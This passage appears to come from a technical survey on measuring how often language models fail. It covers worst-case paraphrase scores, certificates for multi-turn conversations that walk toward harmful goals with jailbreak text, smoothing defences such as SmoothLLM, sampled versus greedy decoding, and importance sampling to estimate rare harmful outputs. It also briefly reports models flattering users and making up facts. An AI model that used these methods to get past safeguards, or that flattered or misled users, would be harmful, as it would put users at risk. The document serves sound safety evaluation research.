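The worst score avoids the weights but depends on the length of the list. For Llama 2 70B, Cao and colleagues calculated the average worst score for every smaller number of wordings:

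| Wordings per query | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst win rate (%) | 29.2 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

They considered ten paraphrases enough because the curve flattens. But the eleventh wording still lowered the score by 0.55 points, almost as much as the 0.60 from the tenth, so more paraphrases would probably lower it further. Chance can also widen the gap. If a model samples one answer per wording, the worst of eleven answers will usually be below average even when the wording has no effect.

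A tester also can't reliably reuse one model's bad wordings on another. Among the three Llama 2 models, only 2% of queries had the same worst wording for all three. The models were also poor at identifying their own bad prompts. Asked to choose between the best and worst wording of a query, the most successful model picked the better one 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) found that quality in Llama 2 13B tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase was further from the original in the model's internal representation, though the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.36). They used this finding to train models on artificial disturbances of that representation, which raised worst-case win rates by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

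Quantiles depend less than the minimum on how many rewordings are tested. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They used 100 prompt templates, which are the fixed text that surrounds each question. Each template gets one accuracy score, and about 5% of templates score at or below the 5% quantile. Adding more templates from the same source makes the estimate of a quantile more precise, but it can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

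Running every template on every question takes 1.4 million answers per model. The paper's method, PromptEval, collects a small sample of them and fits a formula in which template i has a quality θᵢ and question j has a difficulty βⱼ:

Pr[correct] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

The fitted formula fills in the missing results. In more elaborate versions, θᵢ depends on features of the template's text. On MMLU, the method estimated the quantiles accurately using about as much computation as running two templates in full. In the full data, a model's scores on its best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points within a subject, and by much less when averaged over all subjects.

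Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5% quantile as the experience of a user who knows nothing about prompting, but the data don't link templates to the people who would write them. The 100 templates differ in features such as punctuation and layout, and each has a weight of 1/100 because it is on the list. The paper leaves open how to choose the list. Averaging over questions also hides individual failures. If the model scores 90% with every template but fails on different questions with each, every quantile is 90%, even though each question may have a template that makes the model fail.

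The judge's instructions can be reworded too. In another test, Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge model 100 versions of its instructions for comparing four chatbots, and the ranking of the chatbots changed in 36% of the versions.

### Certificates for conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply the same approach to whole conversations with a framework called C3LLM. They had language models write 100 related but less harmful questions for each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. A graph connects two questions if their similarity score falls in a middle range, so that neighbours are related but not near-copies. A Markov process, a random walk whose next step depends only on its current state, then generates a conversation. The state includes the questions already used, which prevents repeats.

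The framework includes four distributions. The first draws questions at random from the whole graph and, with probability 0.2 each, puts a known jailbreak text in front. The second follows lines in the graph. The third does the same but must end on a question close to the harmful goal. The fourth favours questions closer to the goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses. For each goal and distribution, the researchers sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. For cybercrime, the table shows the median lower and upper ends of these intervals over the 40 goals, in per cent.

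| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | Path of related questions | Path ending near the goal | Adaptive walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94 | 47–75 | 54–81 | 54–81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31 | 23–51 | 31–60 | 32–61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21 | 12–37 | 20–47 | 20–47 |
| Nova Premier | 0–7 | 0–11 | 0–11 | 0–7 |

DeepSeek-R1 did worst under the distribution where Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b did best, so no single distribution is hardest for every model. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 70 points in the first column and about 35 in the others.

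Each certificate bounds the probability that a conversation drawn from the stated distribution contains at least one harmful reply, for one model and one judge. It doesn't cover conversations with real users or with an attacker who works differently. A new distribution needs new samples, unless it is close enough to the old one in total variation for the inequality above to give a useful bound.

Wang and colleagues also take a lower bound of 40% to mean that at least 40% of all possible conversations can lead to harm. This interpretation requires every conversation to be equally likely. A random walk is more likely to follow paths through questions with few neighbours, so a small share of the paths could account for much of the probability.

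### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also changes texts at random, but it produces a guarantee for every text in a neighbourhood. *SAFER*, described in the previous section, uses random synonyms. *Text-CRS* (2023) describes the general method, which works with any text classifier and a noise distribution that the developer chooses. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and fills the gaps with similar ones.

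Noise is easiest to analyse when it only deletes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability d, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Let v be the share of runs that produce that label, and suppose someone substitutes r characters in the text.

1. With probability dʳ, the random deletions remove all r of the altered positions. The original and the altered text then leave the same remains and get the same vote.
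2. In the other cases, every vote for the winning label might change. That label therefore keeps a share of at least v − (1 − dʳ).
3. While this is above one half, the label still wins, whichever r characters were substituted.

With d = 0.9 and v = 0.99, the winning label keeps at least 52% after six substitutions but possibly only 47% after seven, so the guarantee covers up to six. This calculation uses the inequality from the start of the section, with 1 − dʳ as an upper limit on the total variation distance between the noisy versions of the two texts. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions, even though the noise consists entirely of deletions. The noise only has to give similar distributions for texts that are a few edits apart, so it doesn't have to resemble an attacker's edits.

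Nobody can compute v exactly for a long text, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. If the bound is too low, the method abstains. The guarantee covers every text within r edits, but because of the sampling, it has a small, chosen chance of being wrong.

On a malware detector, Huang and colleagues certified correct labels for 91% of files against any combination of up to 128 byte edits, using about a thousand runs per file. Trying every altered file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. With a simple majority vote, the formula can certify 128 edits only if d, the chance of deleting each byte, is above 99.4%. A program file can be long enough to remain recognisable after that much deletion, but a 100-character request would keep about half a character on average.

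With synonym noise, the overlap depends on the lists of replacement words. *SAFER* replaces each word with a random word from a list of up to 100. If the lists for a word and its synonym share 98 of 100 words, the overlap for that word is 0.98. After ten such swaps, the overlap is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so vote shares can move by at most 18 percentage points. Longer lists overlap more but distort the text more. In tests of a small network on film reviews, lists of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 65.6% certified accuracy, the share of reviews guaranteed to be labelled correctly. With 100 words the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 words both were below 68%.

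The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original one run directly on the text. An ordinary BERT model classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly but only 20.1% under a synonym attack, while the smoothed version had 87.35% certified accuracy. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which has a model vote on random subsets of a prompt's tokens, explains why the original model isn't covered. If a model receives the whole prompt, its input always includes the altered token, so the overlap is zero and the method can't certify any robustness.

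A smoothing guarantee covers every text in the neighbourhood, so it holds for any distribution of rewordings over those texts, including one chosen by an opponent. It does not cover texts outside the neighbourhood, such as a paraphrase when the guarantee is only for synonym swaps. Changing the noise creates a different smoothed classifier, which needs a new certificate.

### Smoothing around a model that writes answers

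Free-text answers can't simply be counted as votes for a label. Cao and colleagues tried averaging the next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings of a query. This gave Llama 2 70B a win rate of 31.4% whichever wording the user started from, up from 9.4% on its worst wordings. Llama 2 13B fell to 17.3%, below its previous average of 24.0%. The result couldn't vary with the starting wording because the average was always over the same eleven texts. A real user's new wording would produce a different set of paraphrases, and the method doesn't guarantee that it would overlap with the original set.

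Smoothing is simpler for a detector that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a detector based on GPT-4o that reads randomly altered versions of each prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 substituted tokens. For a detector based on Llama 3 8B, it covered 6.41 when an attacker could change only a region added to the request. Both figures are well below the 20 tokens added in the paper's attacks on randomised defences. Those defences held in more than 60% of cases, but Chen and colleagues consider this figure too optimistic, because randomness makes it harder to find attacks that may well exist. Their guarantee applies to the detector's average output over the random alterations, so a system that acts on the result for a single altered prompt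 can still miss a harmful request that the guarantee covers.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, takes the vote after the model has answered. It makes several copies of a prompt with random character changes, has a judge label the answer to each, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack text always stops working once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that success declined gradually with the number of changes and didn't reach zero. For one model and attack, their fitted curve was

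success after k changes ≈ 0.292 exp(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack text with at least k changed characters works with probability at most ε. The curve falls below ε = 0.05 at k = 6. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack text, and the defence changes 24. At least six of the changes fall in the attack text about 98% of the time, so the attack fails on each copy with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. It then fails on a majority of ten independent copies more than 99.9% of the time.

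This guarantee depends on a distribution of attacks as well as on the noise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that another attack they tested would need a larger k. Even for the attack they measured, ε must hold for each attack text, but the curve gives an average over many. Suppose 5% of attack texts survive every change and the rest survive none. The average survival rate is still 5%, but the vote goes wrong every time on the texts that survive, so the defence succeeds on 95% of attack texts however many copies it makes.

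## How should random outputs enter the definition?

Each rewording of a request has its own failure probability. For a fixed prompt x, this is the total probability of all the outputs that the judge labels as failures:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every output y with J(x, y) = 1.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that it is small but above zero for many prompts, including some that nearly always get a refusal, so a single answer to such a prompt will usually look safe. Estimating very small values requires special methods, such as the one in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). An evaluator who knew p(x′) exactly for every rewording would still have to turn those probabilities into a verdict.

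### Four ways to combine rewordings and outputs

The mean failure probability is F(q) from the previous section, the chance that one answer to one randomly drawn rewording is a failure.

The behaviour frequency is the share of rewordings on which the model fails more often than a chosen threshold τ:

Pr[ p(x′) > τ ], with x′ drawn from q.

The worst-query risk is the largest failure probability among n prompts:

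max p(xᵢ), over i = 1, …, n.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Jones and colleagues define the last three for queries from any source, such as the users of a chatbot. The same formulas work for rewordings of one request.

Suppose a request has 100 equally likely rewordings. Model A fails 1% of the time on each rewording. Model B always fails on one rewording and never fails on the other 99.

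| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability | 1% | 1% |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 0.5% | 100% | 1% |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 50% | 0% | 1% |
| Worst-query risk over all 100 rewordings | 1% | 100% |
| Chance of a failure in 100 answers to one random rewording | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of a failure in 100 answers, each to a freshly drawn rewording | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a failure in one answer to each of the 100 rewordings | 63% | 100% |

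Model A's chance of at least one failure in 100 answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, however the user words the request. Model B's chance depends on whether the user changes the wording between answers. A user who picks one random rewording and sends it 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If the user draws a new rewording each time, every draw has a 1% chance of hitting the bad one, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, the same as model A's.

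If each of n answers uses a fresh random rewording, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, which depends only on the mean failure probability F. If all n answers use the same random rewording, the chance is 1 minus the average of (1 − p(x′))ⁿ over rewordings. That average is at least (1 − F)ⁿ because (1 − p)ⁿ is convex in p. Repeating one random rewording therefore never gives a higher risk than drawing fresh ones, and for n above 1 the risks are equal only if every rewording has the same failure probability.

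A test that samples one answer to each randomly drawn rewording can't distinguish these models, however many rewordings it draws. The evaluator needs at least two answers to the same wording. After one failure, a second answer to the same prompt fails 1% of the time for model A and every time for model B. A user of model A can therefore repeat the prompt, but a user of model B has to rephrase it.

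The tolerance ρ used for image classifiers now needs a second number alongside it. The threshold τ says how often a single prompt may fail, and ρ says what share of prompts may exceed that threshold:

Pr[ p(x′) > τ ] ≤ ρ.

For a deterministic classifier, every p(x′) is 0 or 1, so any τ below 1 gives back the original definition. For language models, the choice of τ can reverse a comparison. With τ = 5% and ρ = 0.5%, only model A passes, but with τ = 0.5% and ρ = 2%, only model B does. The mean F limits the behaviour frequency to at most F/τ. If the mean is 1%, at most 2% of rewordings can fail more than half the time.

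Worst-query risk also depends on which prompts the evaluator draws. If the evaluator draws 100 rewordings at random with replacement, the sample has a 63% chance of including model B's bad wording. Model B's worst-query risk is 100% if the sample includes that wording and zero if it doesn't. Jones and colleagues therefore use the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds, and forecast it from smaller tests.

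Low failure probabilities on individual prompts can still add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million probability of failure, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Why "never fails" is out of reach

As noted earlier, ordinary sampling leaves every token some probability, so p(x) is above zero for any prompt with a possible failing answer. Training gives the model a reason to keep it that way. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain that the training penalty for a token that appears in the data is −log P(token), which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model therefore hedges by giving some probability to every token. They treat its next-token distribution as an idealised mixture,

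P = λP* + (1 − λ)Q,

where P* is the true distribution of text, Q is close to uniform, and λ is near 1.

The resulting failure probability can be extremely small. If a failing answer has 20 tokens and each has a probability of one in a million, the model gives that answer once in 10¹²⁰ attempts on average. Nobody will ever see it, so a usable definition needs a threshold above zero.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, apply a similar argument to safety training. They call training "support-preserving" if every output that was possible before training remains possible afterwards, and argue that such training may be unable to remove all harmful outputs, even with a filter of limited computing power. In their tests, the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero. But they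 used keywords to label harmful outputs, and a keyword rule that mislabels 1% of safe answers can produce a floor of about 1% even if no answers are harmful. The theoretical argument only concerns reaching exactly zero, so it doesn't rule out a failure probability of 10⁻¹².

Many systems use truncated sampling, which keeps a set of allowed tokens at each step, gives every other token a probability of zero, and scales up the allowed tokens' probabilities so that they add up to 1. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines all three.

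Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%.

| Rule | Tokens kept | New probability of the 25% token | New probability of the 4% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 5 | 25% | 4% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 2 | 29.4% | 0% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 3 | 26.3% | 0% |
| Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 | 4 | 25.3% | 4.0% |

Truncation removes rare failures but can make common ones more frequent. Top-k and top-p reduce the failure probability p(x) from 4% to zero if the answer fails exactly when it begins with the 4% token, but all three rules make failure more likely if it fails exactly when it begins with the 25% token.

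A failure probability of exactly zero is therefore possible with truncated sampling, but it depends on both the model and the sampling rule. Hewitt and colleagues note that GPT-2, an early language model, gives "Trump" a 96% probability after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. If a model gives the first token of a refusal the same 96%, top-p at 0.95 guarantees that the answer begins with that token, while top-p at 0.97 also allows other first tokens. It is also hard to prove that the failure probability is zero, because even three allowed tokens at each of 100 steps give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible answers, and a sample with no failures covers almost none of them.

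*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of truncation on models that had gone through unlearning (training meant to make a model forget particular information). On a benchmark about fictitious authors, the models leaked little with top-p at 0.2, even at a temperature of 1 and over 128 answers, but with top-p at 1 they leaked even at a temperature of 0.2. This fits how top-p works, since a setting of 0.2 leaves only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%.

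### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, at least in theory, so p(x) can only be 0 or 1. If a model's first token leads to a refusal with probability 60% and to a harmful answer with probability 40%, greedy decoding always produces the refusal, while ordinary sampling fails 40% of the time. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a problem, because with the percentages reversed it fails every time, while sampling fails 60% of the time.

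Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tested four models that never failed on 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. They built a tree of likely continuations up to a fixed length, had a judge label the text at the end of each branch, and added up the probabilities of the harmful branches. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen 2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, about 50 times as high.

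The tree leaves out unlikely tokens and doesn't redistribute their probability. The true probability of harm up to that length therefore lies between the total probability of the tree's harmful continuations and that total plus all the probability left out. This range can be wide, because a tree that keeps 95% of the probability at each step may cover only 36% of it after 20 tokens.

Kapoor and colleagues also calculated a worst-query risk, using the most damaging of 18 fixed jailbreak templates for each request. It was about 0.91 for both Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral 7B, even though Mistral had the most hidden risk of the three on the plain requests. Counting a request as broken if any template ever produced a harmful answer gave 100% for all three models, so that measure did not distinguish them.

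*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed replacing the single greedy answer with a statistical bound based on many sampled answers. If S of n answers are failures, a Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the failure probability p(x) at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.3% if there are no failures in 1,024 answers and about 14% if there are none in 20.

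Some judges give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, for example for how much of a secret an answer reveals. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that the score exceeds a level s:

Pr[score > s] ≤ (share of sampled scores above s) + √( ln(1/α) / 2n ),

with confidence 1 − α. This holds for every level s at once but is much looser for rare events. With 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, the added term alone is 3.8 percentage points. An evaluator who cares about only one level can label scores above it as failures and use the tighter yes-or-no bound. Two further metrics give upper bounds on the mean score and its standard deviation.

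Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy answers suggested that the training had worked, but when they sampled answers, the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. They also tested three models on 100 harmful requests, and greedy decoding again made the models look safer than sampling did. On the fictitious-author benchmark, the average sampled score matched the greedy score for two unlearning methods, but individual answers varied considerably, so some can reveal much more than the greedy score indicates.

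A model can answer correctly without having retained the information. Reisizadeh and colleagues included a model retrained from scratch without the data about the fictitious authors. Its answers counted as leaks 16.9% of the time, and its leakage score was 62.2% for the worst of 128 answers. NPO, a common unlearning method, scored 20.6% for one answer and 74.5% for the worst of 128. Much of that apparent leakage may therefore be guessing, so the comparison with the retrained model is more informative than the raw rate.

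Scholten and colleagues also tried to reduce leaks by training the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens when answering questions about the forgotten material. This makes sampled answers more like the greedy one, which helps only if the greedy answer is safe. They reported less leakage than with NPO alone. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who used a different model and measured meaning instead of word overlap, found slightly more leakage than with NPO alone (24.6% against 20.6% for one answer). They mention only the training penalty in describing the method, whereas Scholten and colleagues also switched to temperature zero when the model was confident.

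Scholten and colleagues give guarantees for fixed prompts and leave inputs within a given edit distance to future work. An evaluator can apply the yes-or-no bound to each of m rewordings with an allowed error of α/m, so that all m bounds hold together with confidence 1 − α. This covers the worst-query risk on that list, but not rewordings outside it. To bound the mean F(q), the evaluator can instead sample one answer to each of n freshly drawn rewordings and apply the same bound to the total number of failures.

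### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

In practice, p(x) can lie between 0 and 1 even under greedy decoding. In the Thinking Machines test mentioned earlier, all 1,000 completions about Richard Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 gave "New York City". If a judge accepted only "Queens", the measured failure probability would be 0.8%.

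The variation comes from the batch-dependent rounding described earlier. Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order of addition can change with batch size. The same batch run twice gives the same result, but a user can't control which batch a request joins.

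When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding chooses. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose different words in the two runs, and the answers then diverged. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy was 9.15 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and 1.04 points on MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, these figures fell to zero and 0.12.

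The definition can include this variation by averaging over serving conditions c, such as the batch size and hardware:

p(x) = Σ w(c) p_c(x),

where w(c) is how often each condition occurs and p_c(x) is the failure probability under that condition. With greedy decoding, each p_c(x) is 0 or 1, but the average can be anything in between. Requests sent at the same moment may also share similar conditions. Their outcomes are then not independent, and the aggregate-risk formula can be wrong.

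Engineers can remove much of this variation. When Thinking Machines replaced the standard routines with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same prompt and sampler state, on the same model and set-up, always produce token scores that match to the last bit. This standard is stricter because scores can differ without changing the chosen token. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. For Gemma 3 4B, all the deterministic modes had mismatches, and one vLLM set-up matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

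Enforcing determinism can slow down a server. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required it forced the whole batch through slower routines and reduced the server's throughput by 56%.

Fixing the random seed helps make an answer repeatable, but it doesn't measure the failure probability p(x). A seed controls the random draws in sampling, while numerical differences need separate treatment (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). On a fully deterministic system, the same seed always gives the same answer, and p(x) is the share of seeds that lead to a failure. Testing one seed gives as little information about that share as testing one greedy answer.

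### Testing for a shift without a failure label

All the measures so far need a judge to decide what counts as a failure. Rauba and colleagues avoid this with distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA), which tests whether a rewording changes the distribution of answers at all.

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the altered one.
2. Measure the similarity of pairs of answers with a sentence encoder's cosine score, described earlier.
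3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original answers in a set P₀, and those between original and altered answers in a set P₁. With k = 20, P₀ has 190 values and P₁ has 400.
4. Measure the difference between the two sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ω = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M). Here M is the average of the two distributions, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/M(v)).
5. Shuffle the 2k answers into two new groups of k and recalculate ω. Repeat this B times.

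The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an ω at least as large as the original) / (1 + B). If the rewording has no effect, the labels "original" and "altered" are arbitrary, so the original ω should look like the shuffled ones. The method shuffles whole answers because each answer contributes to many similarity scores, so the scores are not independent.

Rauba and colleagues tested nine models on a medical question, adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to shift them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles caused a significant shift, but five of the eight tests with other roles did. For Gemma 2 9B, three of the four medical roles caused a significant shift, and none of the other roles did.

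They conclude that the smaller models show no such relationship between role and shift, but Llama 3.1 8B did as well as GPT-3.5 and better than GPT-4, with no significant shifts for medical roles and three for the other roles. Across all models, 18 of 72 tests were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 3.6.

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier version of the work, tests paraphrases directly. The share of paraphrases that caused a significant shift was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 18% for GPT-2, 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35% for SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. The paper concludes that more advanced models are more robust, but the evidence is weak. GPT-2's share is close to GPT-4's, which had a reported spread of 30 points, and GPT-3.5's 5% is what chance would produce if paraphrasing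 had no effect. This version also describes shuffling the similarity scores themselves. The later paper avoids this because the scores are correlated, so some of the shifts may be false alarms.

DBPA measures stability rather than failure. If model A gives the same distribution of answers to all 100 rewordings, the test should find no shift, even though every rewording fails 1% of the time. A model that always fails in the same way would pass too. For model B, the test could find the bad rewording if the failing answers differ enough in meaning from the others. It would also detect a rewording that made the answers better.

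The total variation inequality from the previous section links the two ideas. For outputs, with a judge that applies the same rule to both prompts, it becomes

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ TV( P(· | x), P(· | x′) ).

Two prompts with nearly the same output distribution must have nearly the same failure probability. But ω compares sets of similarity scores and gives no upper limit on the distance between the output distributions. A non-significant result can mean that k was too small or that the encoder did not capture the difference. A new failure that appears in 1% of answers would be absent from most samples of 20 answers.

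Rauba and colleagues partly address the question of which shifts are desirable by having the user sort edits in advance into those that should change the model's answers and those that should not. In one experiment, medical advice should have stayed the same after some edits to a patient's details, such as a new name, and changed after others, such as a different cholesterol level. The best model depended on how many unwanted shifts the user would accept. Phi-3 detected the largest share of the important edits when the limit was 1%, and Mistral 7B did when it was 5%.

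## How can a very small failure probability be measured?

Some failures appear only after thousands of answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without any jailbreak text. For each request, they took one greedy answer and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model gave each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as a failure. The table shows the percentage of requests with at least one failure.

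| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B fails on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B. After 1,000 samples per request the order reverses, so a small test can make the less safe model look safer. Some of the failures may be judge errors, since a judge that mislabels one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests after 10,000 samples each.

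The right-hand column doesn't show how large each failure probability p(x) is. A request that fails on average once in 3,000 answers has a 96% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 answers, so it nearly always counts the same as a request that fails half the time. Telling them apart requires an estimate of p(x) for each request.

### Plain sampling

The simplest estimate is S/n, the number of failures divided by the number of sampled answers. When the failure probability p is small, the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected failures, which takes a million answers if p is one in 10,000 and 100 million if p is one in a million.

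A Clopper–Pearson interval turns the count into a range for p at a chosen confidence level 1 − α. The upper limit p_U is the failure probability at which a count as low as S would have a chance of only α/2. The lower limit p_L is the one at which a count as high as S would have that chance:

Pr[ at most S failures in n answers ] = α/2 when p = p_U,

Pr[ at least S failures in n answers ] = α/2 when p = p_L.

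For 10 failures in 10,000 answers, the 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. For one failure in 10,000 answers, it runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so the upper limit is about 220 times the lower one.

With no failures, the lower limit is zero. The chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α/2 gives

p_U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

After 1,000 answers with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 0.37%. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can use α in place of α/2, which lowers it to 0.30%. This one-sided limit is about 3/n, so showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million answers with no failures. If one of them fails, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million answers in total for the same limit.

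Even after 10,000 answers with no failures, the upper limit of the two-sided confidence interval for the failure probability is 0.037%. Olmo 3 7B had no failures on 82% of the requests in the table, but for any one of these requests the data are compatible with one failure in every 2,700 answers. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent and that the sample size was chosen in advance. If an evaluator decides when to stop by looking at the results, the stated confidence level no longer holds.

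### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes failures more common by drawing answers from a different model, called the proposal, and then corrects for the change. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the proposal gives answer y. Multiplying and dividing each term in the definition of p(x) by Q leaves the sum unchanged:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) J(x, y) = Σ Q(y | x) × [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ] × J(x, y).

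The last expression is an average over answers from the proposal, in which each failure has weight P(y | x)/Q(y | x). The evaluator samples n answers from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. The result is unbiased, meaning it equals p(x) on average.

Suppose a model has only one failing answer, with a probability of 0.1%, and the proposal gives that answer half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 500 of 1,000 answers sampled from the proposal will be failures, so the estimate will be close to 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.1%, with a typical error of 3% of that value. Plain sampling would need about a million answers to be as precise.

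Angell and colleagues made their proposal by changing the internal activations of the model under test (the target) so that it refused less often. A stronger change produces more failures, but it also moves the proposal's answers further from the target's and makes the weights more uneven. Two adjustments bring the proposal closer to the target. One mixes some of the target's probabilities into the choice of every token. The other samples only the first few tokens from the altered model and the rest from the target. The later tokens then have the same probabilities under the proposal and the target, so the weight depends only on the first few. The researchers compared settings on 10% of the requests and then used a single proposal for every request.

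The variance of the estimate shows what makes a good proposal:

variance = (1/n) × [ Σ P(y | x)² / Q(y | x) − p(x)² ], summed over the failing answers y.

The ideal proposal would generate only failing answers, in proportion to their probabilities under the target. Every weight would then equal p(x) and the variance would be zero, but building this proposal requires knowing p(x). In practice, the proposal must be able to produce every failing answer the target can, and no important failure should be much rarer under the proposal than under the target.

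Breaking the second condition can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose a target has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.05%. The proposal produces the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain none of the second kind, so the estimate will be close to 0.05%, half the true value. About one such sample in 1,000 will contain a failure of the second kind, whose weight of 500 will push the estimate above 50%. The estimates are therefore correct on average, even though nearly every one is too low.

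In the tests on harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 proposal answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues also measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Using proposal answers had the largest advantage over direct sampling for flattery, the rarer behaviour. Overall, they report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and that 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. This made it practical to also estimate p(x) for 7,725 rewordings of the harmful requests.

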